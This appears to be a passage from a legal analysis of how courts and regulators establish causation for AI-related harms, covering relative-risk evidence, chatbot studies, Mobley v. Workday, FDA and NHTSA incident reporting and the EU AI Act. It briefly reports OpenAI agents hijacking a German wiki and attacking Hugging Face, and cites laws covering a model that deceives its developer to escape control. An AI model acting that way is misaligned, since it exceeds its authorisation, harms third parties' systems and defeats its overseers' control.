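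Bonta may not have to prove as much about causation as an injured claimant would. A public prosecutor can obtain penalties under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that the unlawful practice injured anyone. The nuisance claim, however, requires a causal connection between OpenAI's conduct and the danger to the public. It is unclear whether Assembly Bill 316 applies, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the state.

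If Hugging Face sued for its own losses, the statute would plainly apply. The but-for test would be easy to satisfy, because the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not run the agents. OpenAI could still argue that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the damage. A jury could then divide responsibility between the two companies, as the jury in *Benavides* did between Tesla and the driver.

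## Proof from patterns across many people

By comparing thousands of chatbot users with thousands of non-users, or older job applicants with younger ones, researchers can show that a system harms people even when nobody can reconstruct a single case. Individual cases are hard to reconstruct because nobody can observe how a teenager's life would have gone without a chatbot, and a rejected applicant rarely learns what the screening software did with the application. However, these comparisons often cannot identify which people the system harmed.

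### Doubling of the risk

Relative risk is the rate of a harm among people exposed to a suspected cause, divided by the rate among people not exposed. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people who don't use a companion chatbot become depressed in a year. If users are otherwise like non-users, 100 of every 10,000 users would have become depressed anyway, and the chatbot caused any additional cases.

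| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 users | Cases expected anyway | Share due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 67% |

The last column is Tian and Pearl's lower bound, applied to people instead of reruns. If a court knows nothing else about a depressed user, it can treat the share in that column as the probability that the chatbot caused her depression. Some courts therefore require a relative risk above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and rejected the claims of children with birth defects because no evidence showed that the drug more than doubled the risk. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), women who had blood clots on newer contraceptive pills lost in the English High Court because the judge put the relative risk, compared with older pills, at about 1.7. At that relative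 risk, the newer pills caused about 41% of the clots.

Other courts treat the doubling as useful evidence but do not require it. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about an asbestos worker with colon cancer, the expert relied on a relative risk of 1.55 and the man's lack of other risk factors. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the lower courts should not have rejected that testimony merely because the figure was below 2.

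This flexibility is justified partly because an average can hide large differences between people. A relative risk of 1.5 could mean that a chatbot has no effect on 90% of users and multiplies the risk by six for the other 10%. The probability of causation would then be 83% for a vulnerable user and zero for everyone else. Medical records showing which group a claimant belongs to would matter more than the average.

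The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has long made the more basic objection that counting extra cases misses harm that would have happened anyway, but later. If 100 of 1,000 chatbot users and 100 of 1,000 non-users become depressed within ten years, the relative risk is 1. Yet the chatbot may have made all 100 of those users depressed years earlier than they would have been without it.

The threshold can also wrongly favour the claimant. A study may report a relative risk of 3 because lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several judges of the UK Supreme Court also warned against relying on statistics alone to decide what happened to one person.

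### What studies of chatbot users show

Published research on chatbots and mental health is far from establishing a reliable relative risk for suicide or delusions. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) reports a survey of about 21,000 people, in which daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms than people who used AI less or not at all. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would account for at most 23% of the cases among daily users (0.3/1.3). The survey measured use and symptoms at the same time, so depression may have led people to use AI more.

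An experiment avoids that problem by assigning people at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so this finding is only a correlation. The study also cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone used one.

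A chatbot can also help. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave a chatbot called Therabot to some of 210 adults with mental health problems and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used it, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. Researchers had built Therabot for treatment and monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that agrees with a delusional user. But it makes it harder for a claimant to argue that talking to chatbots is harmful in general, so she would do better to blame a specific feature.

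In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is useful evidence of what the company could foresee, but not of causation, because it doesn't compare these users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

Suicide is rare, so a good comparison would need a very large number of people. If 10 of every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, researchers would have to follow about 230,000 users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate among users. Only the providers have data on that scale. If a company tested a feature such as memory on a random half of its users, its records might show whether conversations about suicide became more common among them than among the other half. The claimants in the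 coordinated ChatGPT cases have good reason to ask for the results of any such tests in discovery.

### The social media trials

American courts have recently had to decide similar questions about social media. More than 3,000 claims that the platforms addicted and harmed young users are before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) lists the companies' attempts to exclude the claimants' experts, including a joint motion to exclude all their opinions on general causation. If that motion had succeeded, most of the claims might have failed before any jury heard about an individual user.

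Kuhl ruled in September 2025 that 10 of the 11 experts could testify. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), she applied California's *Sargon* standard, which requires a sufficient scientific basis and resembles the federal *Daubert* test. Her ruling allowed the jury to hear the theory but did not endorse it.

Scientific evidence does not always pass this test. In March 2026 a federal court in California excluded the claimants' general causation experts in more than 100 cases that blamed heavy metals in baby food for autism and attention disorders, as Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026) describes. The same month, the federal judge in charge of a parallel group of social media cases excluded key opinions from the defendant companies' experts, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction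 trial* (2026).

The experts in Los Angeles also had to separate the platforms' design from the material that other users posted, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, quotes Kuhl's remark that many of the experts had made the "unsurprising observation" that some of that material can be harmful. A study that measures only hours on Instagram cannot separate the effects of the design from the effects of the posts. People suing over chatbots face a different version of the problem. The chatbot writes the words itself, but a court may still distinguish its design from its expression, as the judge in *Garcia* did.

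Kuhl also asked whether users could describe their own distress to a jury if she excluded the experts. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that she brought up the litigation over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, in which a court excluded the general causation experts and would not let patients testify that the drug caused their diabetes. Patients can't feel what caused their diabetes in the way they can feel that a conversation frightened them. Delusional disorder, which many of the ChatGPT claimants allege, is probably closer to diabetes in this respect.

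In the first trial, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google over Instagram and YouTube. Under California's substantial factor test, she did not have to show that the apps were the only cause of her harm. Meta's lawyer emphasised other difficulties in her childhood, such as bullying. The jury could accept that those difficulties mattered and still find that the apps had made her condition worse. The jury held both companies liable, and they were ordered to pay $6 million in total.

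In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube did too.

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case meant to show both sides how juries would react to the rest. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, explains why later test cases have revealed so little. Three companies settled with the claimant whose trial was due in July, and the claimant then dropped the case against Meta. TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap settled with two more teenagers, with Snap settling last, on the Monday of the week when opening statements were due. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed,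 thinks the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that one feature harmed one person, but would rather not test such a subtle argument on a jury. The one verdict and the confidential settlements are therefore better evidence of the risk of a trial than of whether social media harms children.

### When a disparity explains few refusals

Group data is used differently in disputes over automated decisions, where the harm is often discrimination. Suppose screening software selects 50% of younger applicants for interview and 30% of equally qualified older ones. American regulators traditionally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Here the older applicants' rate is three-fifths of the younger applicants' rate, so the evidence of a group effect is strong.

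If the software rejects 70 of 100 older applicants but would have rejected only 50 at the younger group's rate, 20 of the 70 rejections are excess. The disparity accounts for about 29% of the rejections (20/70). An older applicant who can prove only the two selection rates has not shown that she would more likely than not have got an interview. If the software also favoured some older applicants, it must have wrongly rejected more than 20 others, but the rates alone cannot show how many.

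The problem is worse where almost everyone is rejected. If the software selects 10% of younger applicants and 2% of older ones, younger applicants are five times as likely to succeed. But of the 98 in every 100 older applicants it rejects, 90 would have been rejected even at the younger applicants' rate, so the disparity explains only 8 of the 98 rejections, or about 8%. Even a large disparity in a competitive job market can therefore leave nearly every rejected applicant unable to prove that age made the difference.

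The law can avoid this result by shifting the burden of proof. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once claimants prove a pattern of deliberate discrimination, the employer must show that it had lawful reasons for refusing a particular applicant. Courts have also sometimes calculated the whole group's lost pay and divided it among its members. In the first example, each of the 70 rejected applicants would receive two-sevenths of the value of a lost opportunity. This pays 50 people who lost nothing because of the disparity, but the alternative is to pay nothing to the 20 who lost an opportunity because of it.

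Group data can also be strong enough to decide most individual cases. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. Even without opening a person's file, a reviewer could therefore infer that someone with such a finding was very likely innocent. The same reasoning could help a borrower if a lender's system had wrongly classified most of the people it refused, but not if it only refused one group more often than others.

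### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring is about this gap between group and individual proof. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's human resources software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. His main theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

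On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out what they have to prove: a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal relationship between the two. The causal question therefore concerns the group's results, not why a particular employer turned down Mobley. Lin also reasoned that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that she would have got the job. The court could decide compensation separately, person by person, in a later phase.

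In March 2026 Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). She later refused to allow an immediate appeal. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

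Getting the data has been harder. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the claimants to ask Workday for it. But she ordered Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files as an employer that uses its own tools.

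A company has a legitimate interest in getting confidential advice about its risks, and it might test less without privilege. But privilege is much easier to accept if the claimants can run their own test, which requires the applicants' ages, the software's scores and the outcomes.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, it is a serious weakness at this stage, though Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age.

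Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected, so their experiences will look similar whether or not the software is biased. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. For example, younger applicants might succeed 50% of the time at both, while older ones succeed 45% of the time without the feature and 30% with it. If the employers are otherwise similar, the feature would account for 15 points of the 20-point gap between older and younger applicants at the employers using it, and for 15 of every 70 rejections of older applicants there.

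No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually, and the calculation above shows how weak an individual claim can be.

Governments are moving in different directions on such claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact, but the order did not abolish private lawsuits. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, says that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their reliance on automated hiring technology as a defence to discrimination claims. Like California's ban on blaming the AI, this removes a defence but does not prove causation.

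### What one person can demand in Europe

In the European Union, someone refused a job, loan or benefit can ask for an explanation without suing. Article 86 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

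The lender might explain to a refused borrower that the system gave her a score of 30, that an employee normally refuses anyone below 50, and that nobody overrode the score in her case. This helps at link 3 because it connects the output to the refusal. But Mahale points out that the right does not cover how the system produced its output. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which may know little about a model it bought from someone else. The AI Act's logging duties for these systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, so for now the lender may have to explain a decision that no law required it to record in detail.

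EU data protection law gives people more access to the calculation itself. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her too great a risk. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to turn her personal data into the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If the company relied on trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

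The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to the but-for test. If the credit agency says she would have passed with €200 more monthly income, it has identified a but-for cause of her score.

The explanation still doesn't prove that the system wronged her. Refusing someone because of a low income may be lawful, and the agency chooses which changes to report. If she suspects that the system penalises her neighbourhood, the agency could truthfully answer that changing her postcode alone makes no difference, even though the system can still infer her neighbourhood from her shopping history. To detect the penalty, an expert would have to change both together or compare many applicants from different neighbourhoods. Neither right gives her access to the model or to other people's data. She can still use the explanation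 to decide what disclosure to ask a court to order.

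## Incident and adverse-event reports to regulators

Regulators often have to act before anyone has proved that a product is dangerous, so they require companies to file adverse-event reports when a product may have caused or contributed to harm. One report proves little, but several can prompt an investigation or a recall and help a claimant show that a company knew of a problem. The most developed reporting system covers medical devices, many of which now use AI.

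### What makes a device event reportable

In the earlier case, the radiologist and the image-reading system both missed a visible tumour. Suppose another doctor finds it eight months later, when the patient's life is in danger. The hospital does not know whether the software misled the radiologist.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and its *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets out the reporting rules in 21 CFR Part 803. A hospital must report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a device "caused or contributed to" a patient's death or serious injury, even if it does not know that the device did. The definition covers events in which the device may have been a factor, and it expressly includes user error, so the hospital must still report if a radiologist trusted the software too much.

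| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| The same facilities | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importers | Dangerous malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
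| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection or the FDA has asked for faster reports |

Distributors only have to keep records, and doctors' own offices have no duty to report.

A malfunction is dangerous if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. A manufacturer may therefore have to report a missed tumour even if the radiologist caught it in time. But a device malfunctions only if it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If the specifications give a miss rate of 5%, the manufacturer can argue that one missed tumour is normal performance. That argument doesn't work once a patient has been seriously injured, because the duty to report injuries doesn't depend on a malfunction.

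A company does not have to report an event if its information would lead a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. It must then keep that information and a record of how it decided. A claimant should ask for this file in discovery, because it can show what the company considered and when.

Under Section 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the company caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that it did. Without this protection, companies would have a strong reason not to report doubtful cases, where early warning is most useful.

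### From one report to a recall

The hospital's 10 work days begin when its medical staff learn of the missed tumour. Under FDA's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the manufacturer must investigate each event, evaluate the cause and obtain any information the hospital left out. It must also submit anything it could find out by testing the device. If it has the scan and the right software version, it would be hard to justify not rerunning the scan.

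The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details from a report before publishing it in the database long known as MAUDE. The public usually sees a short narrative and some standard codes. The patient can request all the information about herself.

Suppose the manufacturer investigates and finds that a recent update makes the system miss tumours on scans from one brand of scanner. The manufacturer would normally recall the system voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall if a device is dangerous enough. A software recall often means installing a corrected version while the hospital keeps using the system.

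The patient can use the recall as evidence that the system had a flaw, but it does not prove that the flaw affected her scan, which may have come from another brand of scanner. Installing the correction can erase the version that her expert needs to test, and Part 803 does not require the manufacturer to keep a working copy of it.

### How analysts find a signal

A signal is an event that appears unusually often in the reports about one product. A common way to find one is the proportional reporting ratio:

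proportional reporting ratio = (share of the device's reports that mention the event) / (share of other devices' reports that mention it)

Suppose the FDA has 200 reports about one image-reading system, and 20 of them mention a missed tumour. Among 5,000 reports about other systems, 50 do. The shares are 10% and 1%, so the ratio is 10, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16. This is a strong signal, since drug regulators often treat a ratio of 2 or more as a signal if there are at least three such reports and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

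The ratio of 10 compares shares of reports, so it is not a relative risk. By the formula used for chatbot users in the previous section, a relative risk of 10 would mean a 90% probability that the system caused a given miss. But that formula compares rates among people, and nobody has counted how often doctors used each system.

Knowing the number of scans could reverse the comparison. If hospitals used this system on a million scans, its 20 reports amount to 20 per million. If they used the others on only 500,000 scans, the 50 reports amount to 100 per million, so this system would have the lower reported rate despite its high ratio. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If users had sent another 1,800 reports about a frozen screen, missed tumours would make up 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the signal would disappear even though the system missed just as many tumours.

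Many incidents are never reported to the FDA. In 1986, before hospitals had to report, federal auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. AI errors may go unreported for further reasons. A hospital may discover a missed tumour only months later, if ever, and may then blame the radiologist without considering the software. Publicity increases reporting, as it did with complaints about Toyota's accelerators. The FDA may also receive several reports about one incident.

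The report form identifies the device but has no field for whether its AI component failed. When surgery with a navigation system goes wrong, the fault could be in a camera, the screen, the algorithm or the surgeon's technique, and an analyst has to guess which from a few sentences written by someone who may not have known either. A signal in these reports is a good reason to examine the software, but the software still has to be examined to find out whether it failed.

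### What reports about AI devices show

The most detailed public account is a Reuters investigation from February 2026, republished in full by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reporters compared FDA reports with the agency's list of 1,357 authorised devices that use AI, which the agency says is incomplete. At least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 concerned devices on the list. Only 115 of these reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That count may include problems unrelated to AI and omit reports of AI errors that nobody recognised as such.

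Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a manufacturer or the FDA has decided that something needed correcting. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* cited by Reuters. About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests some products reached the market too early. But a recall of an AI device may concern its battery or labelling, and companies may recall software more readily because it is cheap to correct.

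The most serious reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the system in roughly its first three years on the market. Acclarent, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, and the FDA received at least 100 reports between then and November 2025. At least 10 people were reportedly injured, and two of them allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

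That is about a ninefold increase in reports per year, but if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place. That could be a tracking fault unrelated to the machine learning, which, according to Acclarent, identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points.

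Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One, Donna Fernihough, alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

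Integra is right about what the reports can prove, but the lawsuits can use better evidence. If the system logged the positions it displayed, an expert could compare them with scans of the injury, then run the recorded data through the version without machine learning to see whether the error disappears.

Makers of two other devices gave similar replies. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed abnormal rhythm. It said that some of the other reports involved the data display and that no patient was harmed. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its count. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, had mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that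 the report does not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. The lack of an FDA request is weak reassurance, because the agency may not have examined the report closely.

The FDA's capacity to do so has shrunk. Current and former staff told Reuters that its unit of about 40 AI scientists lost about 15 in the early 2025 cuts. Most AI devices reach the American market without being tested on patients, so an adverse-event report may be the first sign of how a system performs in ordinary use. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products.

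### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the June 2025 version of the order, a company has five days to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag went off. The company must report such a crash even if nobody suspects that the software was to blame.

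If the order had existed in 2019, it would have covered the crash in *Benavides*, because Autopilot was on and someone died. Tesla could not have avoided reporting by arguing that the driver had overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator. A trigger that doesn't depend on causation is harder to evade, but it also covers many crashes where the software was not at fault, such as when another driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind.

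The data have the same weakness as the FDA's, because they don't include the miles that each system drove. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also learn of minor collisions that a competitor without this feature would miss, so its larger number of reports may reflect better monitoring rather than worse driving.

A crash report is useful only if it is complete. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and so concealed the part of her injuries that was easiest to attribute to the software rather than the human driver. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the reports.

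### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

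Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in ordinary cases
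- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

A provider could also try to delay the start of the outer limits. An incident counts as serious only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a provider might claim that it was not aware of any serious incident until it had worked out the cause. That reading would make the outer limits almost pointless, because they would prevent delay only if they run from when the provider knows of the harm and has reason to suspect its system.

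The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the but-for test, though the link need only be probable. Indirect causation is enough, as when a system analyses a medical image wrongly and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, which the FDA's rule expressly includes. Under this exclusion, a provider could decide for itself that a radiologist was to blame and never report the case to the authority.

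After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During its investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft treats updating software, changing log files and overwriting training data as possible alterations. For example, if a job-screening system has been rejecting women, the provider would have to tell the authorities before retraining the model to find out why.

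This gives claimants less protection than it seems to, because the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission, and Article 73 does not expressly require it to keep a copy of the old version. A claimant should still send her own preservation letter.

Article 73 also leaves out many of the accidents discussed so far. For AI in medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since a separate EU regulation already requires reports of deaths and injuries. The Commission's example of the misread medical image would therefore usually fall under that regulation. Banks that already report incidents under financial rules have a similar exemption. The draft limits rights-based reports to significant interference on a large scale. A lender would not have to report one unfair refusal, but it might have to report a model that systematically rejects people from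 minority neighbourhoods.

The delivery robot is probably outside Article 73 too. According to the draft, the article does not apply to AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The AI Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, moved machinery into a similar category (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

### Which European duties bind today

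Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus changed that date only for specific provisions. White & Case state that the postponement for high-risk systems is limited to Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it already applies.

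When legislators reached their provisional agreement, however, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules due for delay. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the first section of Chapter III, which Mahale includes among the postponed sections. A provider could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so there is nothing to report. An authority could answer that legislators chose which duties to postpone and left Article 73 alone. The authority seems to have the better argument, because otherwise the article would apply to nothing for more than a year. A cautious provider would report incidents during that period.

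The deployer's own duty and the duty to keep logs are both in Chapter III, so both are clearly postponed. When the deployer's duty does apply, the draft guidance would give the deployer 24 hours to inform the provider.

The European Commission is also late in issuing guidance on Article 73. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. When it proposed the Omnibus two months later, it still described the guidance as in preparation.

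### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". This duty already applies, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

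OpenAI, which has signed the code, filed a report in 2026 after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no serious damage to property was apparent. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases. The code also says that companies should consider near misses in their own risk assessments, though the Act does not mention near misses.

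Another gap concerns unreleased models. OpenAI said that an internal model it had never released was chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and TNW points out that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model goes on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

American state laws have a similar problem. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company would often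 have to investigate thoroughly to know whether these conditions were met, but reporting is meant to start such an investigation. Even when a report is required, the laws ask for little more than the date and a short summary.

A regulator's follow-up questions may produce more useful evidence than the first report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In a case like *California v. OpenAI*, dated answers to the first question would help a court decide what the company could have foreseen before July.

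### How courts use the reports

In American courts, a claimant can most easily use adverse-event reports to prove notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of a danger. Suppose the manufacturer of the image-reading system had received 12 reports of missed tumours in dense tissue before the patient's scan. The patient can offer them to show that the manufacturer should have warned hospitals, even if nobody knows whether all 12 were accurate. The reports must concern a similar problem and have arrived in time for the manufacturer to act, so reports that arrived after her scan would not help.

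Using the same reports to prove that the software missed her tumour is much harder. The people who wrote them are usually not in court for cross-examination, so courts generally exclude the reports as hearsay when a party offers them to prove that their contents are true. Judges also require the earlier events to be more similar to hers. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected testimony from experts who relied partly on such reports to link a diet product containing ephedra to strokes and a heart attack. It held that uncontrolled anecdotes are among the least reliable grounds for an opinion on causation.

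The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors accused the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, of hiding reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The Court held that such reports can matter to investors even when they are too few to be statistically significant, but that their existence alone does not show that a drug is causing the events. A company may therefore have to take reports seriously long before they are enough to prove a claim against it.

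Whether a claimant can use a report also depends on who wrote it. Federal law generally bars the use of a hospital's mandatory device report in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the information was false. A manufacturer's report has no such protection. Section 803.16 lets the manufacturer deny that the report is an admission. But if its engineers investigated and wrote that the software had failed, the claimant can try to use their statement against the manufacturer. The manufacturer can answer that it was reporting a preliminary suspicion, as the rule required.

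Manufacturers cannot safely rely on a low number of reports either. A company that received only three complaints about a system used on a million scans will argue that the system is safe, but the claimant can reply that most failures go unreported. The company's argument is stronger if it actively looked for failures, for example by comparing a sample of "clear" scans with the patients' later diagnoses.

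Failing to report can itself lead to a claim. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court applying Arizona law allowed a paralysed man to argue that the maker of his pain pump had wrongly withheld reports from the FDA. Arizona's Supreme Court rejected that theory in 2018. Where courts accept it, the claimant has to prove causation by showing that a timely report would have led to a warning, that the warning would have reached her doctor, and that the doctor would then have acted differently.

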